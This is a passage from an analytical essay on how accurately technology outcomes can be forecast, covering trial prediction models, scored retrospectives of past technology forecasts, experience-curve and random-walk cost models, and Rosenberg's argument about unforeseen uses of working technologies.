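Computer models have also had moderate success. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that a model using the text of trial records achieved AUCs of 0.66 for phase I, 0.60 for phase II and 0.66 for phase III. Success was thus hardest to predict in phase II, and no easier to predict in phase III than in phase I. *DeepImagine* (2026) found that about half of 14,451 recent phase II and III trials had missed their main goals, and that language models did poorly when asked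 directly to predict the results. The models did substantially better after they were trained to predict how a trial's result would change if one feature, such as the rules for admitting patients, were different.

Some models that predict final approval have reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.81, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. Trial outcomes were among their most useful inputs, so part of their performance came from tests that companies had already run on the same drugs.

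## The record of published technology forecasts

When someone forecasts the result of a drug trial, the drug already exists and the result is due at a roughly known time. Published technology forecasts often concern products that nobody can yet buy, and predict the year by which people will have them. Several researchers have checked old collections of these forecasts and counted how many came true. If premise 3 is right, forecasts about technologies that already worked at the time should have done better than forecasts about unproven ones.

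### Two early collections

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, George Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. He summarises comparisons between kinds of forecaster and kinds of prediction, but none between stages of development.

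One of his results that still bears on the claim is that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Most effects come late, once many people use the technology, so the last stage was harder to foresee. But a forecaster who writes before a technology exists has to be right about two things to predict its effects. If the technology has a 60% chance of arriving and the forecaster has a 60% chance of guessing what people will then do with it, the prediction has only a 36% chance of being right.

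In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 and 2 meant a remarkable or a good prediction that had come true, 3 meant one that might still come true, and 4 and 5 meant failures. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met this standard.

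This rule conflates whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, it averages about 2.4 and fails, although most judges think it came true. If four give it a 1 and four give it a 3, it averages 2 and passes, although only half think it came true.

Kahn and Wiener got 45% right over 33 years, but they had expected to do much better. According to Luke Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Their odds for a separate list of "less likely" innovations imply chances of up to 83%, so they presumably put the main hundred higher still. Someone who gave each of the hundred a 90% chance would have a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for someone who gave each a 45% chance.

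About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggested that by 1967, computing and communication equipment had been getting more capable and cheaper for long enough that forecasters could see the trend.

The best and worst forecasts give some support to premise 3. The four with the best ratings included many uses for lasers, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Lasers had existed since 1960, companies had been buying computers since the early 1950s, and a satellite had relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, which nobody had shown to be possible. But another of the worst was the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, which had already worked in 1962, when American engineers used one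 to blow a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. That forecast failed because the fallout meant hardly anyone wanted the method. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts by field and not by stage, so the evidence for the premise is limited to a few extreme cases.

### Military forecasts for 2020

The same contrast between fields appears in forecasts that look about equally far ahead. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions from the 1990s about what ground forces would have by 2020. Their sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a defence analyst's book, an Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out vague statements and dropped caveats such as "if research goes well", leaving 81 plain claims.

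Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army then scored each claim in their own fields from 0 to 1. A claim scored 1 if, in any technologically developed country, the technology had reached TRL 8 (a finished system that has passed its tests), was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

Claims about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while claims about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and the forecast horizon can't explain much of it, because every forecast was for roughly 20 to 30 years ahead. Kott and Perconti suspect that the maturity of the technologies contributed to the gap, but their data can't confirm this because they did not record how mature each technology was when the forecasters wrote.

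### Forecast horizon and method

The largest effort to score technology forecasts began at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that worked for the US Defense Department. In the first round, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 310 forecasts. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon from the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

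Forecasters who extended a numerical trend also did better than those who relied on opinion, mainly because they were better at dates. Expert panels had the most forecasts that came true at some point, so experts seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a second round, in which analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts with short horizons and those based on numerical trends again did better.

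Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), written at Open Philanthropy's request, then applied the method to forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 well-known documents and covered population and economics as well as technology. Mullins and her team checked 435 forecasts, and 35% succeeded. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 37% succeeded.

In Mullins's study, the forecast horizon made no clear difference. The success rate was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The scoring rule partly accounts for this, since it lets a ten-year forecast miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast miss by nine. If errors grow in proportion to the horizon, short and long forecasts will have the same success rate. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep drop in success at longer horizons, so the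 samples must also differ. Mullins's included many forecasts about population, which changes slowly.

Numerical trends did best among the methods with a reasonable number of forecasts, at 48%, and expert panels did worst, at 16%. However, this largely compares documents rather than methods, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study and all the non-numerical trend forecasts came from one NASA report.

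Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time, but the expert panels scored below 21%. Her test showed only that they were not significantly worse than guessing.

She also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But she could measure the error in years only when the predicted event had happened, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, so this finding leaves out many of the most over-optimistic forecasts.

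### How much depends on the scoring

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions, 1890–1940 | Had come true or was on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, from 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 310 | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
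| Mullins | 435, all for ten years or more | Within 30% of the horizon, or within a stated range of dates | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s for 2020 | Working system by 2020, with part marks | Average mark of 76% |

The military forecasters were not necessarily twice as good as Mullins's, because the two groups were scored by different rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have armed drones by 2020. The United States first fired a missile from a Predator drone in 2001. Kott and Perconti's judges would give the forecast full marks, because armed drones existed by 2020. The 30% rule would count it as wrong, because a 25-year forecast may miss by at most 7.5 years and the drones came about 19 years early.

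Forecasts that come true late cause the opposite problem. According to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted in the 1960s that computer utilities, an early idea of cloud computing, would be common by the 1980s, which was about thirty years too early. Relying on that forecast would have lost an investor money, but it might have helped a university decide what to study. Kott and Perconti therefore also count a forecast as right if it pointed to a research direction people still pursue, and by that measure 89% of the 81 claims they assessed were right.

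Vague wording leaves even more to the scorer's judgment. The 1964 RAND study predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser observes that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. A judge who has used the internet for years may also be more likely than a judge in 1991 to think the prediction describes it. The study also predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's team had to do a moderate or large amount of interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they checked.

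Judges can disagree even about machines they know well. One of the military claims was that a "combat air platform" would use tilting rotors. Of the assessors whose marks Kott and Perconti print, six gave it half a mark and one gave it nothing. The tilt-rotor V-22 Osprey had been in service since 2007, but it mainly carries troops and cargo. The judges presumably differed over whether that counts as combat.

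Forecasters who grade their own work tend to report higher scores. The futurist Andy Hines says that he and his colleagues scored about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), Hines graded forecasts for 2025 about sixteen years early, so he had to judge which were on course.

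The measured success rate may depend as much on which forecasts are scored as on how they are scored. Mullins's team could check only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unchecked forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer the middle of that range, but nobody knows whether the forecasts that could be checked were also easier to get right.

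Outside formal studies, people mostly keep the forecasts that make a good story. Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, lists confident predictions with dates, most of which failed, and concludes that clever people consistently underestimate how long hard technologies take. The conclusion may be right, but a hand-picked list of 82 can't show how common the mistake is, because someone could make an equally long list of predictions that came true.

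### Whether anyone can learn from these records

People who have examined similar evidence disagree about how good futurists are. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued that their record seems fine. He had commissioned a grading of predictions made by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The results varied, but he thought they counted against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded a different group of well-known futurists and was much less impressed. He put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, while Kurzweil claimed 78%, though the two figures may not cover the same predictions.

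Part of the disagreement is about standards. A success rate of 40% is poor for someone who claimed to be nearly certain, but might be excellent for someone who named forty unlikely inventions. Luu also concluded that good forecasters differ from bad ones in studying the details of their subject. Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference seems to contradict this, but experts can make predictions without checking the relevant data.

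Muehlhauser doubts that old forecasts can settle such questions, writing in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. He cites vague wording, missing records, and forecasters who rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each one 90%. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show how hard the predictions were, and anyone can get a high score by predicting that the population will keep growing. He doesn't find the random-guess baselines used by Fye and colleagues or by Mullins convincing either. Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their predictions.

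He considers a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock the closest to adequate of the long-range studies. Tetlock gave experts carefully worded questions and asked them for probabilities, but most of the questions were about politics and economics, and few of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due when Tetlock published in 2005.

Muehlhauser's objections are more serious for a single success rate than for a comparison within one study, where the same judges apply the same rule. Albright's comparison of computing with other fields is therefore more trustworthy than his overall success rate of 45%, unless the computing forecasts were easier to get right.

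Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by committing to their predictions in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published forecasts with dates up to 2050 on 1 January 2018, and scores them in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019). He leaves the original text unedited and plans to score the forecasts every year, so he can't quietly drop the failures, but he still judges them himself.

### Stage apart from horizon, field and method

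Fye and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether a technology's stage affects forecast accuracy. According to New Space Economy, they examined nine attributes, including technology maturity, and only forecasting method and forecast horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. At face value, this is evidence against premise 3.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, though. Suppose half of the 310 forecasts were about mature technologies and 40% of them succeeded, while 30% of the other half did. With 155 forecasts in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points. A real gap of 10 points would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level slightly more than half the time.

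Maturity is also hard to separate from method. Nobody can extend a numerical trend until people have built and measured a technology for some years. If mature technologies are easier to forecast because they have such trends, an analysis that attributes the accuracy to the method will show little effect of maturity. According to the National Research Council, the 1964 RAND study asked its panel for scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Fewer than a fifth of the forecasts Mullins checked from that study succeeded, compared with 68% of those from NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended numerical trends. The gap could come from the technologies' stage of development, the method or the people involved.

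Better data would record each technology's maturity before the outcome is known and keep the forecast horizon the same. The IEEE Computer Society's *Technology Predictions Scorecard* (2024) describes yearly forecasts that come close to this. A committee grades each technology's maturity in January and checks its predictions later in the year. But the committee grades its own predictions, and a year is too short to learn much about technologies still in the laboratory. Following one technology for longer means the horizon no longer stays the same. *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (2015) reports that frequent revision makes forecasts of health technologies more accurate, but each revision is made both at a later stage of development and closer to the forecast date.

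Success rates also leave out the technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their study and others like it. This omission matters especially for unknown science, where forecasters usually fail by making no forecast at all. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world of 1992. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main means of transport, and none foresaw the computer, genetic engineering or quantum physics. A scorer who checked only what they wrote would not count those omissions as errors, so published records probably make early-stage forecasting look better than it is.

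Long use in industry was not enough to make forecasts about a technology accurate. Transport was an old industry in 1967, yet the accuracy of forecasts in Albright's infrastructure and transport category was below about 50%. Computers had been on sale for only about fifteen years, but their cost and performance had improved steadily, so forecasters could extrapolate the trend.

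## Cost and performance trends of established technologies

Researchers have gathered cost records for dozens of products besides computers, including transistors, plastics, solar panels and beer, and measured how well people could have forecast each product's later costs by extending its past trend. Researchers can also use these records to test premise 3 more fairly, by comparing forecasts made equally far ahead from different amounts of past data.

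### Experience curves and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product gets cheaper by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Engineers call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law:

*c* = *a* *x*⁻ʷ

Here *c* is the cost of one unit, adjusted for inflation, *x* is cumulative production, and *a* and *w* are constants fitted to past data. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ. If *w* is 0.32, a product that costs $100 after a thousand units will cost about $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand.

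The rival formula generalises Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. It has cost falling by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces:

*c* = *c*₀ exp(−*rt*)

The difference matters to a government considering whether to subsidise a technology. If Wright's law describes the cause of progress, buying more solar panels makes them cheaper sooner, but if Moore's law does, their cost falls over time however many are bought, and the government could wait.

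Past data seldom show whether costs fall with time or with cumulative production. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that if cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, both formulas give the same forecast, with *w* = *r*/*g*. Solar power fits both. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the energy it supplies grew by 44% a year for thirty years, which makes *g* about 0.36. Module costs fell by about 10% a year, so *w* is about 0.27, which means that costs fell by 17% with each doubling of cumulative production.

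*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on each year's output did worse at short range. The most elaborate formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the paper left it out of the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) also found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

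The tests overstate even that slight advantage for Wright's law, because they used the actual production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict those figures too.

### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also predicts the size of its own errors. Let *y* be the logarithm of a product's cost. Each year it changes by an average amount *μ*, which is negative if the cost is falling, plus a random shock *n*:

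*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The product's volatility, *s*, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, the next year's fall starts from the higher price. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a trend line to the whole record and forecast from the line, so their one-year forecast for solar power began with an implausible sudden drop.

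To forecast *T* years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest cost and adds *T* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The result can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and *T* of them have a combined variance of *s*²*T*. The forecaster has also estimated the trend from only *m* changes, so the estimate has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Multiplying the trend by *T* multiplies that variance by *T*², giving *s*²*T*²/*m*. The total is

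*s*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*).

The table gives the typical error of a ten-year forecast with *s* = 0.15, the volatility of solar modules. The typical error is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor of the forecast.

| Years of past data | Variance from new shocks | Variance from misjudging the trend | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.450 | Factor of 2.3 |
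| 30 | 0.225 | 0.075 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.225 | 0 | Factor of 1.6 |

With five years of data, a forecast of $100 has a range of about $44 to $227. With thirty years, the range narrows to about $58 to $173. Maturity helps because a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the trend, not because the technology is better understood. But more data can't remove the error from future shocks, which account for most of the total once the record is much longer than the forecast horizon. A longer record also improves short forecasts only slightly. The typical error one year ahead is 18% with five years of data and 16% with thirty.

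### Testing the model on old data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. Forecasters often skip this step. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 327 articles that seemed to extrapolate technology trends. Only 25 both described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against held-back data.

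Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies, basing each on the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to a tendency for one year of unusually fast progress to be followed by another, which makes shocks accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. The correction they adopted raises the three typical errors in the table to about 2.9, 2.1 and 1.9.

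The evidence only partly supports that explanation. The strength of the link between successive years was set at 0.63, on a scale where zero means no link, to match the forecast errors. Estimates taken directly from the cost records averaged about 0.25, which was too low to explain those errors. Some of the excess error may therefore have another cause, such as changing trends. Measurement must add some error too, because what counts as a "unit" changes over time. A television set of 1970 was much better than one of 1950, and the cost per set doesn't reflect that improvement.

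They also varied the length of the record while holding the forecast horizon fixed. Errors fell steadily as they used more past data, up to 16 years, roughly as the model predicts if trends are stable. This is the clearest support so far for premise 3, but only for a narrow version of it, because the test varied how much data the forecaster used rather than the product's age. Someone who forecasts a century-old product from its last five annual prices gains nothing from the other ninety-five years. The model also assumes that each product's volatility stays the same throughout its life, so it leaves open whether technologies become steadier as they age.

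### Products of the same age

Volatility differs greatly between products. The figures below come from Farmer and Lafond's data, with the typical error calculated with the simple formula.

| Product | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility | Typical error ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (United States) | 79 | 2% | 0.02 | Factor of 1.07 |
| Aluminium | 40 | 2% | 0.08 | Factor of 1.3 |
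| Acrylic fibre | 13 | 10% | 0.06 | Factor of 1.3 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 2.4 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 0.38 | Factor of 3.9 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of 35 |

How long people have been making a product is a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast its cost, unless the costs being compared are about equally volatile. Acrylic fibre, with 13 years of data, is easier to forecast than memory chips, with 37. DNA sequencing also has 13 years of data, but its cost is close to unpredictable a decade ahead. Forty years of data at the same volatility would only reduce the uncertainty in that forecast to a factor of about 19.

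Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile, with about three-quarters of a percentage point of extra volatility for each extra percentage point of yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement magnifies fluctuations.

The ranking changes, however, if the forecaster predicts the year in which a product will reach a given price. This is comparatively easy for rapidly improving technologies, even though their prices are hard to predict. If a memory chip's cost differs from its forecast by a factor of 3.9, the chip is only about three years ahead of or behind its trend, because the cost falls so fast. For transistors, the gap is under two years. For aluminium, a factor of 1.3 is equivalent to well over ten years of progress.

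### Technologies that leave no record

Long cost records, like histories of successful drugs, mostly leave out failures. Farmer and Lafond deliberately narrowed their sample further. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which forecasters at the time could not have seen. They found that randomly discarding half of the remaining technologies made little difference, but this doesn't test the effect of dropping the 13, because all the remaining technologies had improved.

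Stagnant technologies can also be predictable. According to Way and colleagues, inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Carbon capture has got no cheaper in fifty years of commercial use in oil fields. The price of coal has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years without any lasting trend, so a forecast made in 1900 of no change by 2000 would have been fairly good. A random walk model would have overestimated the likely error of that forecast, because fuel prices tend to drift back towards their long-run average.

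The reply works only once people know which group a technology belongs to, and early in a technology's commercial life a forecaster may be unable to tell whether it is improving. With a volatility of 0.15 and five years of data, the standard error of the estimated trend is 0.067. If a product's cost is falling by 10% a year, its trend would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero. After thirty years of data, it would be nearly four standard errors from zero.

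The choice of formula also matters more for a young technology. Suppose a machine has two incompatible designs, with 1 gigawatt of the first installed and 7 of the second, and each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%. If only experience with the same design counts, one more gigawatt of the first makes it 20% cheaper. If experience with both designs counts equally, the total rises only from 8 to 9 gigawatts, and the saving is under 4%. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, different but defensible assumptions about who learns from whom gave materially different cost projections at the same learning rate.

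Forecasters can estimate a technology's cost trend from the trends of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised, then look up how fast costs fell for technologies of that type. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This is promising, but the test covered only three technologies whose history was already known, and wide ranges could also produce a high overlap.

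### When a trend breaks

Cost and performance trends can change in rate or direction. The number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years, according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021). Over ten years, the first rate multiplies the number by about 1,000 and the second by 32. The cost of building American coal plants fell for most of the twentieth century but began to rise around 1980.

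Farmer and Lafond answer that their records include several such breaks, so the measured errors already allow for them, and that breaks have not been large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a good answer for someone forecasting many products, but less reassuring for someone with a stake in one of them. It also covers only the kinds of break that happened to these products within about twenty years of a forecast. At horizons beyond eleven years, the hindcasts also began to overestimate progress slightly, on average.

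Physical limits are the obvious reason to expect a trend to break, as with the coal burned per kilowatt-hour. A model in which cost falls by a constant percentage has no minimum cost. But people who put minimum costs into their models have guessed badly. Way and colleagues collected the minimums that energy modellers had assumed for solar power systems since 1997, and actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them.

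### Experts and models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws starting from various past years, against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. For 2030, the experts again gave narrower ranges than the models. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident.

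Every method, including the models, underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policy and market changes across the energy sector. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the team's warning that it had studied one period and a set of related technologies. Because the same subsidies and growth in Chinese manufacturing helped all six technologies, they are closer to one or two independent tests than to six.

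Large models of the energy system greatly underestimated the fall in solar costs. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade. The modellers did not offer these projections as forecasts, but governments used them to plan. The same models did better on fossil fuels. That is not necessarily evidence that older technologies are easier to forecast, because a modeller who habitually expects little change will do well on any technology whose cost changes little.

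Social pressure may also discourage experts from forecasting large cost declines. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they say something will get 80% cheaper in ten years, even though solar power had done so. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports wind specialists' forecasts for 2050, which amount to declines of 1.5 to 2.2% a year over about thirty years. Way and colleagues put wind power's past rate of decline near 10% a year, and the cost of Danish turbines in Farmer and Lafond's data fell by 4% a year. The specialists therefore expected costs to fall much more slowly than they had in the past, though it is too early to judge their accuracy.

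### Solar power and batteries since the forecasts

Farmer and Lafond forecast solar module prices starting from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. For 2025, their corrected formula gives a central forecast of about 25 cents, with a 95% range from 5 cents to $1.27. By 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 dollars. Many of those factories were losing money because the industry had overbuilt, and American buyers, whose imports faced tariffs, paid more than twice as much. The central forecast correctly predicted that prices would fall but underestimated how fast, and the Chinese price was near the bottom of a very wide range.

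Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, but costs fell more slowly than the trend. In the United States, electricity from unsubsidised home systems still cost more than 12 cents. Electricity from large solar plants usually costs about two-thirds as much as from home systems, which implies a forecast of 4 cents, and the world average for new plants in 2020 was a little under 6. The costs of wiring, labour, permits and finance have followed slower trends than the cost of panels, so forecasts can be good for panels but poor for the electricity they produce.

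Battery pack prices have stayed close to the long-run trend in battery costs, which Way and colleagues put at a fall of about 10% a year. The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to about $110 in 2025, or roughly 9% a year after inflation, despite a rise in 2022 when lithium became scarce. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many official projections used in energy models are still too pessimistic about both solar power and batteries.

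How much solar power people will install is harder to predict than what the panels will cost. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast with 90% confidence that solar will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, a range whose top is 16 times its bottom. Uncertainty about production shrinks when an experience curve is used to predict cost. If the curve's exponent *w* is 0.3, a factor of 16 uncertainty in cumulative production would make the cost uncertain by a factor of only 2.3. This doesn't help a factory planner who needs to know how many panels to make.

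## What stays hard to predict once a technology works

A manufacturer can know how well next year's product will work, and roughly what it will cost, without knowing what people will do with it. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Nathan Rosenberg argues that some uncertainties shrink once a device works, but new ones appear, mostly about what the device is good for and whether anyone will pay for it. He disagrees with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the entrepreneur who first brings an invention to market settles the big uncertainties, so that everyone who follows is a "mere imitator".

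### Uses that nobody foresaw

Einstein worked out the physics behind the laser in 1916, and the first laser worked in 1960. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the idea because light had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. By the early 1990s, cables that carried laser light through glass fibres could handle nearly 1.5 million. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecast that lasers would have many uses was among their best, but it was too general to help a telephone company choose which use to invest in.

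Before 1950, most people who thought about computers expected a handful of them to meet the world's needs. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing. The transistor came from a search for something to replace the hot, unreliable vacuum tubes in telephone equipment, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*. The New York Times reported the invention in a weekly column of radio news and suggested it might improve hearing aids.

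Rosenberg's first explanation is that new devices arrive in a primitive form. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. He thinks the low estimates of demand were reasonable for such machines, but that forecasters failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Cost trends can help forecasters avoid this kind of mistake, but in 1949 there was no trend to extend. Experts made a similar error about jet engines. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over 1 for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

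A device may also depend on other inventions. In the early 1960s, lasers were of little use to telephone companies, which had to wait for better glass fibre. Electric power was available from the early 1880s, but only 25% of American factories used it in 1910, rising to 75% by 1930. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit fully, and many waited until the old ones wore out. Rosenberg suggested that the economic benefits of computers might also still lie ahead. The economist Luc Soete, commenting on the paper, distrusted predictions based on historical analogy. American productivity growth roughly doubled over the following decade, so Rosenberg's guess was a good one, although growth later slowed again.

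Finally, people often find that a solution to one problem also works for another. The steam engine began as a mine pump, and engineers later put it in ships and locomotives. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than 20 conditions. Regulatory review was the most predictable stage for drugs, but only whether the regulator would approve a drug was predictable, not all the ways doctors would later use it.

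Rosenberg calls this "ignorance" rather than uncertainty, because decision-makers lack even rough probabilities for the possible outcomes. This resembles the harsher reading of the claim about unknown science, but he applies it to devices that already work. If he is right, such ignorance can also occur after the earliest stage.

His evidence is weaker than his examples make it seem. He admits it is anecdotal, though he chose the cases for their economic importance. Soete replied that historians may be interested in these technologies because their effects were surprising, and asked for a fuller list of major technologies. Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than other predictions, which is better evidence because it rests on many predictions.

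Some people did foresee the uses. Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a way to send private messages to places wires couldn't reach, such as ships. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, pictured it bringing news and music into every home. A forecaster at the time would have had to decide which of them to believe. As with drugs, base rates don't settle such choices. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also commented on Rosenberg's paper, notes that 70% of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year, but that figure doesn't identify which products will last.

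### When events elsewhere change a product's value

Marshall and Meckling's study of weapons counted "utility", or how useful the finished weapon would be, as part of a project's success, alongside its cost, performance and date. They mostly set utility aside because they could not quantify it, but they thought the uncertainty about it was highly significant. Around 1950 the United States was developing air-breathing intercontinental missiles, which took in air like jet aircraft. Planners did not foresee American hydrogen warheads or how quickly the Soviet Union would develop nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles. Hydrogen warheads made ballistic missiles far more useful, partly because a larger explosion makes up for poor aim, and the air-breathing missiles lost much of their purpose. The Air Force cancelled one of them, the Navaho, in 1957.

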